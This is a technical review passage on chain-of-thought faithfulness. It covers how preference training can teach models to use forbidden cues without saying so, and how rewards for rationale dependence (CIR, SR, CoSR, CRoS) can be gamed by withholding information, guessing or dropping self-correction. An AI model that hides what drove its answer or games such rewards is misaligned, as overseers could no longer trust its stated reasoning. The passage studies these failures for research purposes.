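Preference training can make rationales less honest. Companies often use a reward model, a network trained to score responses as people would, to decide which responses to reinforce. It reads the prompt and the response but has no information about how the model reached its answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, tested what follows from this with two tasks in which the prompt contains a cue and forbids the model to use it:

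- In the "math book" task, the model solves an algebra problem. The prompt also includes a short book of problems with the solution to this one, and tells the model not to use the solutions.
- In the pronoun task, the model chooses "his" or "her" for a sentence that mentions someone's profession, with an instruction not to rely on stereotypes.

In the math task, the reward models gave high scores to correct answers but lower scores to responses that mentioned using the book. A model can therefore score well by using the book without mentioning it.

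For each prompt, Ferreira and colleagues sampled ten responses from Llama-3.1-8B and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a pair for DPO. To test whether the model relied on the cue, they removed it from the prompt and asked again. Before DPO, the forbidden solution in the book raised accuracy from 56.7% to 74.8%, but only 1.6% of responses acknowledged it. After DPO with the larger of two reward models, the solution raised accuracy from 57.7% to 81.6%, and 4.3% of responses acknowledged it. The accuracy gain from the solution therefore grew by almost 6 percentage points, while the acknowledgment rate grew by less than 3.

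Their proposed remedy gives the reward model the missing information. Before the reward model scores a response, they append a confession such as "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." They tried two rules for when to do this. The broad rule adds the confession whenever removing the cue changes the answer. The narrow rule also requires that the answer with the cue is the one the cue points to.

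The next table shows results with the larger reward model. It gives the share of responses that Ferreira and colleagues count as unfaithful, which are those where the answer matches the cue, the answer changes when the cue is removed, and the rationale doesn't acknowledge the cue.

| Training | Math book | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| DPO, ordinary scores | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| DPO, broad rule | 28.3% | 10.7% |
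| DPO, narrow rule | 23.6% | 12.3% |

The narrow rule worked well on pronouns but barely helped on math. With a majority vote over 16 sampled answers, ordinary DPO raised the unfaithful share in the math task from 27.2% to 33.9%, and the narrow rule lowered it only to 32.5%. The harm from ordinary DPO also depends on the reward model, since with the smaller one it slightly lowered the unfaithful share on pronouns, to 13.2%.

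Noise may explain some of the weakness in mathematics. When choosing training pairs, Ferreira and colleagues compared each response with a single sampled response to the prompt without the cue. Without the solution, the model's sampled answers were right only about 56% of the time. If the model solved a problem honestly, the comparison answer would be wrong in roughly 44% of cases, and the honest response would wrongly be given a confession. Comparing against several samples would reduce this error.

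The same issue affects their test of a method without training, in which the reward model picks the best of several responses. They report that the share of unfaithful answers rises with the number of responses, but they compared the best response generated with the cue to a random one generated without it. Picking the best of 16 raises accuracy even when the book is no help, so this comparison would show more "unfaithful" answers whether or not the model used the book more. When they picked the best of 16 in both conditions, the advantage from the solution shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0. On pronouns, the gap grew from 7.6 points to 20.9.

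Even where the remedy works, it mainly teaches the model not to use the cue. The confession is added to every response that the test flags, including those that already acknowledge the cue, so the model gains nothing by acknowledging it. In the math task, the narrow rule lowered the acknowledgment rate from 4.3% to 2.9%. In the pronoun task, the rate rose from 25.8% to 29.5%, but the language model that judged acknowledgments agreed with human labels only 79% of the time on that task.

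Ferreira and colleagues never edit a rationale, so their results measure disclosure and don't show whether answers depend on the stated reasoning. Their remedy also requires someone to know in advance which cue to remove. When they tested the models from the math task on software questions in the same format, the narrow rule reduced the benefit from the forbidden solutions in three of four comparisons, by about 2 points each time.

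## Rewarding dependence during reinforcement learning

Most of the supervised and preference methods train on rationales that another model wrote in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own rationales during training, so a trainer can score how much the answer depends on each one and add that score to the reward for a correct answer. Researchers disagree about how the reward for correct answers alone affects this dependence, which determines whether the added score is necessary.

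### What outcome rewards do alone

The broadest test is in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. A Stanford team used GRPO and an outcome reward to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. The tasks include solving equations, rotating matrices and filling in small sudoku grids, with 20,000 training examples for each.

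CIR, which measures how much the answer's probability changes as the rationale grows, fell on 19 of the 40 tasks. SR, which measures whether a second model can reach the answer from the rationale without the question, fell on 17. Training therefore had no consistent effect on either measure. Tasks that started with high scores tended to end with high scores (rank correlation 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR).

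Some rationales lost all their content. On futoshiki, a number puzzle similar to sudoku, Llama-3.2-3B ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text in the prompt.

The Stanford team also trained models to answer directly, with otherwise identical settings. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the models that answered directly were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. On tasks where either score ended high, the models that wrote rationales were 18 points more accurate. This is good evidence that the low scores reflect something real, because accuracy doesn't depend on how CIR and SR are defined.

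CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The CIR formula may be part of the reason. Suppose a rationale raises the probability of the model's answer from 0 to 0.05. Each term in CIR is then at most about 0.025 bits, even though all of that probability comes from the rationale. As training raises the probability a model gives its answers, CIR can rise further. This can't explain why CIR fell on so many tasks, though, since reinforcement learning usually raises that probability.

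On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, outcome rewards raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. This fits Jia and Mu's finding that models use their rationales more on problems they can't answer directly.

### Why studies of outcome rewards disagree

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion by comparing published versions of two open 7-billion-parameter models, MiMo and Olmo-3, at different stages of training. The test inserts a flawed argument into the model's reasoning and counts the response as faithful if the argument changes the model's reasoning or answer and everything the model writes is coherent. Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the share of faithful responses from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3.

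In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) used GRPO to train two models on mathematics, code, science and instruction following, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. They then planted misleading hints and had another model judge from the rationale whether the hint had influenced the answer. They found improvements in a score from 0 to 1 that combines the shares of influenced and uninfluenced answers the judge identified correctly.

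| Study | Models | Training tasks | Measure | Effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* | Qwen2.5 (1.5B, 3B, 7B), Llama-3.2-3B | Puzzles, algorithms, mathematics | CIR and SR | Mixed |
| Han and colleagues | MiMo-7B, Olmo-3-7B | Chosen by the models' developers | Coherence and response to a flawed argument | Fell by 10 to 14 points after supervised fine-tuning |
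| Xiong and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Mathematics, code, science, instructions | Detecting the influence of a hint | Usually rose early, then leveled off |

The gains that Xiong and colleagues found depended on the training data. In the first 300 steps, the score rose by 0.17 with instruction-following data but only 0.06 with science questions. In the next 500 steps it rose much less, and with mathematics it fell by 0.04. The early figures are also somewhat inflated because they use the best result from those 300 steps, and the highest of several noisy measurements will usually exceed the starting value even if nothing has changed.

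These gains in disclosure don't necessarily mean that the answers depended more on the rationales. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt. In versions of the models with higher scores, the answer tokens tended to attend less to the rationale. But attention is only a rough guide to dependence. In another test, they changed the conclusion at the end of a rationale and checked whether the answer changed to match. Versions of Qwen3-4B that did better on this test also tended to have higher hint scores, so that model's dependence on its rationales may have increased.

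The decline that Han and colleagues found may not be a decline in dependence. In most failures across the 12 models in their main experiment, the model responded incoherently to the flawed argument rather than ignoring it. A model that silently corrects the flaw and gives the right answer also fails the test, and rewarding right answers may well encourage such corrections. The decline appeared only when reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning. A version of MiMo trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model scored 58.7%, almost the same as the base model's 59.3%.

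Basu and Chakraborty credit reinforcement learning with increasing dependence, partly because deleting a step changed the answer far more often for DeepSeek-R1-32B (91% on school mathematics) than for DeepSeek-V3.2 (4%). But DeepSeek-R1-32B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the outputs of its larger R1 model, so it has a different base model from V3.2 and learned by imitation rather than from rewards.

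Outcome rewards seem to strengthen dependence when a task requires written reasoning, and to leave it unchanged or weaken it when the model can find a shortcut. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), a study of models that rate image quality, is therefore too broad when it says earlier work shows that outcome rewards raise accuracy without making rationales causally important. The results on MATH are a clear exception. Applying all these measures to the same models before and after training would settle much of the disagreement.

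### Adding CIR to the reward

The Stanford team added a score for dependence to the outcome reward. With CIR, each training step works as follows:

1. The model samples eight responses to the same question, each with a rationale and an answer.
2. A program scores each answer for correctness, from 0 to 1.
3. The trainer cuts each rationale at ten evenly spaced points and makes the model answer from each shortened version. It records the probability of the answer that the model originally gave.
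4. The trainer computes CIR from these ten points instead of from every token, which makes it affordable.
5. The reward is the correctness score plus β × CIR, where β is a weight.
6. GRPO compares each reward with the average for the group and makes the better responses more likely.

The table shows how this could work with four responses and β = 1. The numbers are invented.

| Response | Correctness | CIR | Reward | Difference from average |
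|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.30 | 1.30 | +0.60 |
| B | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 | +0.35 |
| C | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| D | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.65 |

With an outcome reward alone, A and B would both be 0.5 above the average. Adding CIR favors A, whose answer depended more on its rationale.

CIR matters most when all the responses in a group are correct. The outcome reward is then the same for each of them, so CIR alone determines which ones GRPO reinforces. Standard GRPO also divides reward differences by their standard deviation within the group. If all eight answers are right, small differences in CIR can therefore affect the update as much as the difference between right and wrong answers does in other groups.

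When all the responses are wrong, GRPO also reinforces the rationales that did most to determine a wrong answer. In one published example of what this can look like, the model trained with CIR was asked to find the minimum number of swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It filled two lists with unexplained numbers, most of them three digits long, and then gave 557 as its answer.

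This method uses the shortened rationales only for scoring, and its update makes complete responses more or less likely. The supervised losses in SCOTT and CSR instead train the model on altered rationales, so they directly change how it reacts to them. With this method, the model mainly learns to write the kind of rationale that its answers already depend on, and training can't reinforce such rationales if the model never samples one.

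### Adding SR to the reward

The SR version replaces steps 3 to 5. A program deletes the answer from the rationale, and GPT-4o-mini then answers from the rationale twice, once with the question and once without it. It is instructed to follow the rationale exactly, use no outside knowledge and reply "no answer found" if it can't reach an answer. The reward is the correctness score, plus a weight α if the two answers match.

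This is expensive because, even with four responses per question instead of eight, 20,000 questions require 160,000 calls to GPT-4o-mini for each task. The Stanford team repeated the CIR experiment with three more random seeds but couldn't afford to do the same for SR.

The team also scored the rationales with SR–, the stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, to check whether the model had raised its SR by copying the question. SR– also rose, so copying doesn't explain the whole gain. But they used SR– only for evaluation, so the model could still raise its training reward by copying.

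One published rationale for a hexadecimal arithmetic problem, written by a model trained with SR, shows another weakness of the reward. Its calculations end at 0x45befea53, but the next sentence gives the answer as −0xa. If GPT-4o-mini reached the first number both times, SR would be 1, even though the model's answer was unrelated to the calculation.

### What the rewards achieved

Both rewards raised CIR and SR above their levels with the outcome reward alone, and training on one generally improved the other. The Stanford team got the best results with α and β set to 1. Final accuracy was about the same as with the outcome reward alone. Three additional runs with CIR and a β of 0.8 confirmed this, though accuracy rose more slowly at first.

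The rationales also became more concrete. One task was to rotate a matrix clockwise by 810 degrees, which is the same as 90 degrees. The baseline model's rationale only described a procedure, transposing the matrix and reversing the order of the rows, which rotates it counterclockwise. The model trained with CIR wrote out its matrix, with rows 6 6 and 0 6, and then the correct result, with rows 0 6 and 6 6, so a reader can check its rationale line by line.

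In an outside test, adding CIR lowered accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, trained Gemma-3-4B on two ReasoningGym tasks and tested it on five others. Accuracy on the new tasks was 41.8% with the outcome reward alone, 43.8% with SR added, and 34.2% with CIR added, which was below the untrained model's 37.0%. On the two training tasks, CIR lowered accuracy by only 2 points, so the Stanford result may hold only for the kinds of problem the model trained on. They also found that the existing rewards could make rationales less informative.

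Neither reward reliably improved accuracy on tasks where the base model scored near zero. This is unsurprising, because the rewards contain no information about how to solve the problem, and the correctness score can't guide the model when every sampled answer is wrong. The rewards still made some of the rationales on these tasks more specific, which helps a reader find the mistake.

### Learning from expert rationales first

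A few examples of good reasoning may be more useful than a reward for dependence. The Stanford team used o3-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI, to write step-by-step solutions for eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near zero. They fine-tuned the small model on 2, 8, 64 or 512 of these solutions, leaving the final answers out of the loss, and then trained it with the ordinary outcome reward. The table gives approximate scores at the end of training.

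| Expert rationales | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved with the expert rationales: it leveled off at about 30% without them and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. The dependence rewards barely changed accuracy.

No part of this training rewarded dependence, yet CIR rose to about eight times what it was without expert rationales. This supports the team's hypothesis that the model had bypassed its rationales because it couldn't write useful ones. Once the model had a workable method, the outcome reward favored using it, and CIR and SR kept rising during reinforcement learning. Han and colleagues found the opposite for reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. The two studies differ in their models, amount of fine-tuning and measures, so it's hard to say which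 difference explains the conflicting results.

The comparison between expert rationales and rewards isn't entirely fair, because only the rationales show how to solve the task. Part of the gain in SR also comes from the prompt, which told o3-mini to make sure that a verifier could follow the reasoning and reach the same answer. Still, starting with expert rationales looks like the better choice for a trainer who can get even a few dozen good ones. The rewards are more useful when no stronger model is available, or as an addition to the rationales.

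### Rewarding the model when a missing step changes the answer

Basu and Chakraborty propose a simpler reward, Contrastive Step Reinforcement (CoSR). During training, a program drops a random step from the rationale. The model receives a reward if its answer changes and a penalty if it stays the same. Unlike SR, CoSR needs no second model. A variant called LC-CoSR adds a limit that is supposed to stop training from reducing dependence.

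The evidence for both is very thin. Basu and Chakraborty trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 200 school math problems and reported average rewards of −0.343 for GRPO with an outcome reward, −0.141 for CoSR and −0.129 for LC-CoSR. They describe these averages as a measure of task performance, but CoSR's reward includes a term for dependence and the outcome reward doesn't, so the averages can't be used to tell which method produced the better model. They also didn't measure how often deleting a step changed the answer after training, although they used that test in their own survey.

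The limit in LC-CoSR has no effect. It requires V to stay above a minimum, which Basu and Chakraborty set at −0.05. V is the average KL divergence between the model's answer probabilities with the full rationale and with one step missing, and KL divergence is never negative, so V always meets the requirement. Basu and Chakraborty report that V stayed at 0.0000035 throughout training, which suggests that removing a step made almost no difference to the answer. They instead take the value as a sign that the method preserves reasoning.

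### A bonus for correct decisions that depend on the rationale

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tested a dependence reward much more carefully and found no measurable benefit. Their model, Qwen3-8B, follows a conversation between several people and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is right about 13% of the time. The model writes a rationale before each decision and receives this reward:

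reward = correctness × (1 + 0.3 × dependence)

A decision counts as dependent on its rationale if cutting the rationale short changes the decision. A correct decision earns a reward of 1.3 if it is dependent and 1 if it isn't. A wrong decision earns nothing, so this design doesn't reward rationales that lead to wrong answers.

The dependence bonus made no clear difference to decision quality. On a score that gives equal weight to speaking and staying silent, the untrained model reached 0.536 and the model trained only for correctness reached 0.520. Models trained with two versions of the bonus reached 0.549 and 0.500. In the original setup, about 15 of every 16 groups produced no update because every response in the group earned the same reward. More varied sampling, larger groups and longer training reduced that share to about 3 in 16, but performance didn't improve.

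To test whether dependence had increased, Mendi and Bent used a control that most studies lack, in which they replaced the whole rationale with neutral filler of the same length. In the untrained model, cutting the rationale in half changed 27.7% of the decisions, while the filler changed 40.3%. Much of the effect of cutting the rationale therefore comes from disrupting the usual format rather than from dependence on the reasoning. Without any reasoning, this model decides to speak at almost every point in the conversation, and damaging the rationale makes it more likely to do so.

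The difference between these two figures, 12.6 points, is their estimate of how much the content of the rationale's first half matters. They calculated it for three training runs with each reward:

| Training | Difference between filler and cut rationale (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| Correctness only | 4.6, −7.0, 11.0 |
| Correctness and dependence | 8.0, 11.0, 6.3 |

The runs with the dependence bonus scored higher on average, but the runs with the correctness reward vary so much that three of each are too few to establish a difference. All six trained models scored below the untrained one, so if anything, reinforcement learning reduced the influence of the rationale's content, even when the reward was meant to increase it.

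Mendi and Bent also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the model's decision from its hidden states. Before the rationale, a probe for the untrained model scored 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, barely better than a classifier given only the conversation (0.63). The score stayed about the same until three quarters of the way through the rationale, then rose to 0.98 at the end. The model therefore seems to decide late in its reasoning. Neither reward changed this pattern much. But a probe at the end may partly be detecting a conclusion the model has already written, so the high final score doesn't show that the earlier reasoning produced the decision.

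The bonus probably failed because it gave the model an incentive to stay silent more often and to depend on having some rationale, regardless of its content. When damaging the rationale changed a decision, the change was nearly always from silence to speaking, so correct decisions to stay silent could earn the bonus much more easily than correct decisions to speak.

CIR may have a similar weakness, since it also makes the model answer from a shortened rationale without comparing the result to neutral text. Part of any rise in CIR could come from sensitivity to an unusual format. Mendi and Bent suggest basing the reward on a comparison that controls for content. In their task, a decision would get the bonus only if the model's own partial rationale preserved it and filler of the same length didn't.

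## How dependence rewards are gamed, and reordering steps as a remedy

A model could earn Mendi and Bent's bonus without using the content of its rationale, and other dependence rewards have similar loopholes. Yu and colleagues trained one model with each of four such rewards and recorded how its writing changed. They then proposed a fifth, CRoS (Causality Reward on Scrambled CoTs), which changes the order of the reasoning steps but not their content. CRoS avoided the worst writing patterns that the other rewards produced, and accuracy rose, but it is much less certain that the answers depend more on the rationales.

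Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train Gemma-3-4B on 12,000 ReasoningGym puzzles of two kinds. In AIW puzzles, the model must work out, for example, how many female colleagues someone has from facts about other people's colleagues. In Survo puzzles, it must fill in the missing numbers in a grid with known row and column sums. Before training, the model solved 2% of these puzzles. Every run used the outcome reward and a small reward for correct formatting, and only correct responses could earn a dependence reward.

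### Leaving information out

The simplest truncation reward uses early answering. Yu and colleagues kept the first 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the reasoning steps, made the model answer from each version, and set the reward to the share of these answers that differed from the final one. A model can score well on this by guessing. Suppose a puzzle has four possible answers and the model picks one at random. If its final guess is right, a fresh guess from a shortened rationale will differ three times out of four, so the reward averages 0.75 even though the rationale had no influence. Yu and colleagues suspect that their model learned something like this, writing less useful text so that its answers became closer to guesses.

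That explanation doesn't work for CIR, which compares probabilities rather than sampled answers. If the guesser gives its answer a probability of 0.25 at every cut, CIR is zero. A model can easily raise CIR by holding back whatever settles the answer. Suppose the answer's probability is 0.1 until the rationale settles it and 0.9 afterward. If that happens halfway through, five of the ten cuts contribute 0.531 bits each, and CIR is 0.27. If the model writes vaguely until the last line, all ten cuts contribute and CIR doubles to 0.53, even though the rationale is nearly useless to a reader.

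Both truncation rewards made the rationales much shorter. Rationales averaged 350 tokens with early answering and 316 with CIR, compared with 1,890 with the outcome reward alone. A few very long responses inflate the last average, but the medians were also much lower, at 286 and 264 compared with 972. A language model judged 41% of the steps informative with early answering and 31% with CIR, compared with 52% with the outcome reward. Only 27% of rationales explicitly derived the final answer with early answering and 30% with CIR, compared with 74% for the model trained with CRoS.

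Adding SR to the CIR reward partly repaired this. The average length rose to 1,376 tokens, and accuracy on unseen tasks rose from 34.2% to 38.2%, still below the 41.8% reached with the outcome reward.

### Giving up self-correction

For the adding-mistakes reward, a frozen copy of Gemma inserts a wrong conclusion at one of five points in the rationale, and the model in training continues from there. The reward is the share of insertions that change the final answer, so a model loses reward when it writes "wait, that's wrong" and fixes the error. Jia and Mu's experiments suggest how much good behavior this could discourage. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, their main judge classed 36.3% of continuations as open corrections, although human annotators found that the judge overcounted corrections.

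With this reward, the share of Gemma's rationales that contained words such as "wait" or "actually" fell from 18% to 12%. This is weak evidence by itself, because the rationales were 60% shorter than with the outcome reward and so had fewer places for such words. In Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, the share of steps that tried out a calculation fell from 80% to 31%, which is more convincing evidence of reduced exploration. Average accuracy on unseen tasks stayed within two points of the outcome reward's, so the model could evidently do without much of this exploration on these puzzles.

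### Scoring a rationale by shuffling it

CRoS is an attempt to disturb the reasoning without removing information or adding errors. For each response, the score takes four steps:

1. A program splits the rationale into lines and treats each line as a reasoning step.
2. It draws two random orders that differ enough from the original one. Yu and colleagues exclude rationales with fewer than four steps.
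3. A frozen copy of the model from before training reads the question and the original rationale. It computes ℓ, the average log-probability per token of the answer that the model in training gave. It then does the same with each shuffled rationale.
4. The score is the drop in ℓ:

CRoS score = ℓ(original) − ½ × [ℓ(first shuffle) + ℓ(second shuffle)]

If ℓ is −0.2 with the original order and −1.0 and −1.4 with the two shuffled orders, the score is −0.2 − (−1.2) = 1.0. Shuffling lowers the typical probability per token from 0.82 to 0.30.

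The program uses Kendall's τ to measure how thoroughly the steps are shuffled. τ is the number of pairs of steps still in their original order minus the number of reversed pairs, all divided by the total number of pairs. The order 2, 1, 3, 4 reverses one of six pairs, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The order 3, 1, 4, 2 reverses three, so τ = 0. The program looks for orders with a τ of 0.3 or less.

Log-probabilities vary widely between questions, so Yu and colleagues don't use the score directly as a reward. They rank the correct responses to each question by score and space the ranks evenly from −1 to 1. With four correct responses, the values are −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. They multiply these values by 0.3 and add them to the outcome reward. Excluding the format reward, the four responses receive 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, and a wrong response receives 0. If the weight were 1 instead of 0.3, the lowest-ranked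 correct response would also receive 0.

Ranking was essential. The raw score with a weight of 1 gave 34.5% accuracy on unseen tasks, averaged over five difficulty levels, compared with 38.0% for the outcome reward. Ranking the scores raised accuracy to 39.8%, and lowering the weight to 0.3 raised it to 41.3%. But ranking discards the size of the differences between scores, so two correct responses with nearly identical scores still get −1 and 1, even if their scores differ only because of the random shuffle.

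To test how much each score reacts to content, Yu and colleagues also inserted an answer-revealing sentence at different points in a rationale. Depending on the position, the early-answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, the adding-mistakes score from 0.36 to 0.54, and the CRoS score from 0.07 to 0.12. They conclude that CRoS is the most stable, but the scores have different units. In relative terms, CRoS varied by a factor of 1.7, more than adding mistakes (1.5) and less than early answering (2.7). CRoS may also be low simply because the frozen model copied the answer from the inserted sentence, wherever the shuffle had put it.

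Their criticism of the older tests does have independent support. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) damaged the last third of rationales for GSM8K problems. This lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 76 points when the rationales ended by stating the answer, but by 4 points when Garcia had first removed that statement and kept the reasoning. Much of what such tests detect is where the rationale states the answer.

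### What shuffling can and can't detect

With early answering and CIR, the model in training also produces the answers from shortened rationales, so it can raise its reward by changing how it answers them. CRoS prevents this by using a frozen, older copy of the model, but it therefore scores the text and not the trained model's use of it. A model could learn to answer directly from the question and still write rationales whose order strongly affects the older copy's predictions. SR and LAS share this weakness, although the older copy probably resembles the trained model more than an unrelated verifier would.

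A more basic problem is that an answer can depend entirely on a rationale whose steps work in any order. For example, if a rationale has the lines "3 apples cost 6 dollars", "4 pears cost 4 dollars" and "the total is 10 dollars", the first two are interchangeable, and the third gives the answer wherever it appears. A longer rationale of this kind would get a CRoS score near zero.

Such rationales seem to be common. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) shuffled the lines of rationales that three large models had written and made each model answer immediately. The table gives accuracy in percent with the lines in their original order, then shuffled.

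| Model | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0 / 78.0 | 55.9 / 46.3 | 58.1 / 55.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3 / 90.9 | 50.3 / 43.4 | 71.2 / 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7 / 89.7 | 63.5 / 61.0 | 78.8 / 78.8 |

Chen and colleagues claim that shuffling a rationale's lines lowers scores by less than half a point in all three domains, but their own programming results contradict this. In mathematics, though, the models' answers depended almost completely on the rationales, yet line order hardly mattered. Without any rationale, two of the models solved none of the problems and GPT-OSS solved 4%. The models also did more than find the stated answer. When Chen and colleagues masked every occurrence of it, GPT-OSS still solved 73.3% of the problems with the lines in order and 71.3% with the lines shuffled.

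CRoS uses probabilities, so it can detect changes too small to alter an answer. It also compares only responses to the same question. If all of them score near zero, the ranking is mostly noise, which slows training but doesn't bias it. Bias arises when the responses differ in style, because a solution that divides a problem into independent parts will tend to rank below one that works through a single long chain, even if both are correct and the model relied on the reasoning in each.

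The second style isn't obviously better. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025) takes the opposite approach to CRoS by training models on logic problems with reordered solution steps. Average accuracy was 1.7 to 3.0 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning on rationales.

CRoS may also have a loophole. Garcia gave models correct reasoning that ended with a wrong answer, and models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, compared with about 1% at 32 billion parameters. If a 4-billion-parameter frozen model behaves like the smaller models, the model being trained could earn a high score by listing several wrong candidates and then the right one, with no reasoning between them. Shuffling would often leave a wrong candidate at the end, which would lower the answer's probability. Since 74% of the rationales from CRoS training explicitly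 derived their answer, the model probably didn't do this often, but nobody has tested for it.

Yu and colleagues don't report the obvious check, which is to cut, damage or replace the trained model's rationales and see whether its answers change more often than before training. A gain on one measure may not carry over to others. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models, including Gemma-3-4B, to score better on one test that alters the rationale, then scored them on the other measures. Those scores improved in only 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on another.

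### Accuracy on unseen tasks

Yu and colleagues tested the trained models on five new ReasoningGym tasks on which writing a rationale improves accuracy: Countdown, the 24 game, zebra puzzles, logic circuits and puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The first test had 100 problems per task, and a later one had 500.

| Training | Accuracy, 100 per task | Accuracy, 500 per task |
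|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| Outcome reward only | 41.8% | 43.6% |
| Early answering | 34.2% | 34.3% |
| CIR | 34.2% | 35.4% |
| Adding mistakes | 43.0% | 41.9% |
| SR | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| CRoS | 46.8% | 44.9% |

CRoS scored highest in both tests, but its lead over the outcome reward fell from 5.0 points in the smaller test to 1.3 in the larger one, which is the better guide. On the two training tasks, CRoS and the outcome reward tied at 34.5%.

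With the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, CRoS reached 58.4% and the outcome reward 56.4%, though the outcome reward was slightly ahead at the hardest level (34.0% against 32.6%). Yu and colleagues tried only these two model sizes, both small by current standards. If line order affects large models as little as Chen and colleagues' results suggest, CRoS may have little to measure in them.

### Why the CIR reward lowered accuracy here

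The low accuracy with CIR conflicts with *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, where adding CIR to the reward left final accuracy about the same. Most of the conflict concerns unseen tasks, since the CIR reward lowered Gemma's accuracy only a little on its training tasks. The Stanford team didn't report accuracy on unseen tasks for this reward.

The result also depends on the training set. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two others and got a different result each time. The table gives accuracy on unseen tasks.

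| Training problems | Outcome reward | CIR | CRoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIW and Survo | 41.8% | 34.2% | 46.8% |
| Survo only | 39.2% | 43.4% | 45.0% |
| Five game tasks | 40.8% | 39.2% | 41.0% |

After training on Survo alone, the model scored 4.2 points higher with the CIR reward than with the outcome reward, so rewarding CIR doesn't always damage reasoning on new tasks. Adding AIW may have made withholding information easier or more rewarding, although the Survo run was also shorter (200 steps instead of 300).

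The two studies also used different models and length limits. The Stanford team used Qwen2.5-3B and limited rationales to 1,024 tokens, while Yu and colleagues used Gemma-3-4B and limited the whole response to 4,096 tokens. On some puzzles, Qwen's whole rationale was a single sentence that restated the task. In the Stanford team's results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, tasks with longer rationales tended to have a higher CIR (correlation 0.7). A model that writes almost nothing may have to write more to raise its CIR, whereas one that already writes at length can raise it by cutting text. This is a guess, but it would explain why the same reward produced more concrete rationales in one study and emptier ones in the other.

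The form of the reward accounts for part of the loss. The Stanford team added raw CIR to the reward of every response, with a weight of 1. Yu and colleagues used the same weight but gave the bonus only to correct responses, which should, if anything, have protected accuracy. When they instead used CIR ranks with a weight of 0.3, as with CRoS, accuracy on unseen tasks rose from 34.2% to 39.4%, closing most of the gap to the outcome reward's 41.8%. In this fairer comparison, CRoS still leads CIR by 7.4 points.

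No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. The easiest first step would be to test the Stanford team's Qwen models on unseen ReasoningGym tasks, because that requires no new training.

### Are the rationales better?

Yu and colleagues also report higher reasoning quality, using a measure called CoT-Pass@K from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). The ordinary measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K sampled responses has the right answer. CoT-Pass@K also requires a judge, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to approve that response's reasoning. If D of G responses to a question have both a right answer and approved reasoning, then:

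CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Suppose three of four responses are right but the judge approves the reasoning of only one. For K = 2, Pass@K is 1, because any two responses include a right one. CoT-Pass@K is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

Averaged over several values of K from 1 to 128, CoT-Pass@K was 43.4% with CRoS and 41.4% with the outcome reward. But the gain seems to come from more right answers rather than better reasoning. With CRoS, 45.8% of single responses had the right answer and 19.4% also had reasoning the judge approved, so the approved share of right answers was 42%. With the outcome reward, the figures were 44.2%, 18.8% and 43%. Early answering had the highest approved share, 48%, although its rationales were short and seldom derived their answers. In the 12-billion-parameter model, CRoS raised the approved share from 46%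 to 51%, but adding mistakes raised it to 54%.

The judge is unreliable. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested it on 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. The judge approved 90% of the intact solutions, 92% after a program changed a number in the middle, and 71% after the program replaced the final answer with a wrong one. These were small edits to long solutions, so clumsier errors in short puzzles may be easier to catch, and the judge did reject more than half of Gemma's right answers. But it isn't clear why it rejected them, and a 2-point difference in CoT-Pass@K is poor evidence about the quality of reasoning.

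### More hints acknowledged, more hints followed

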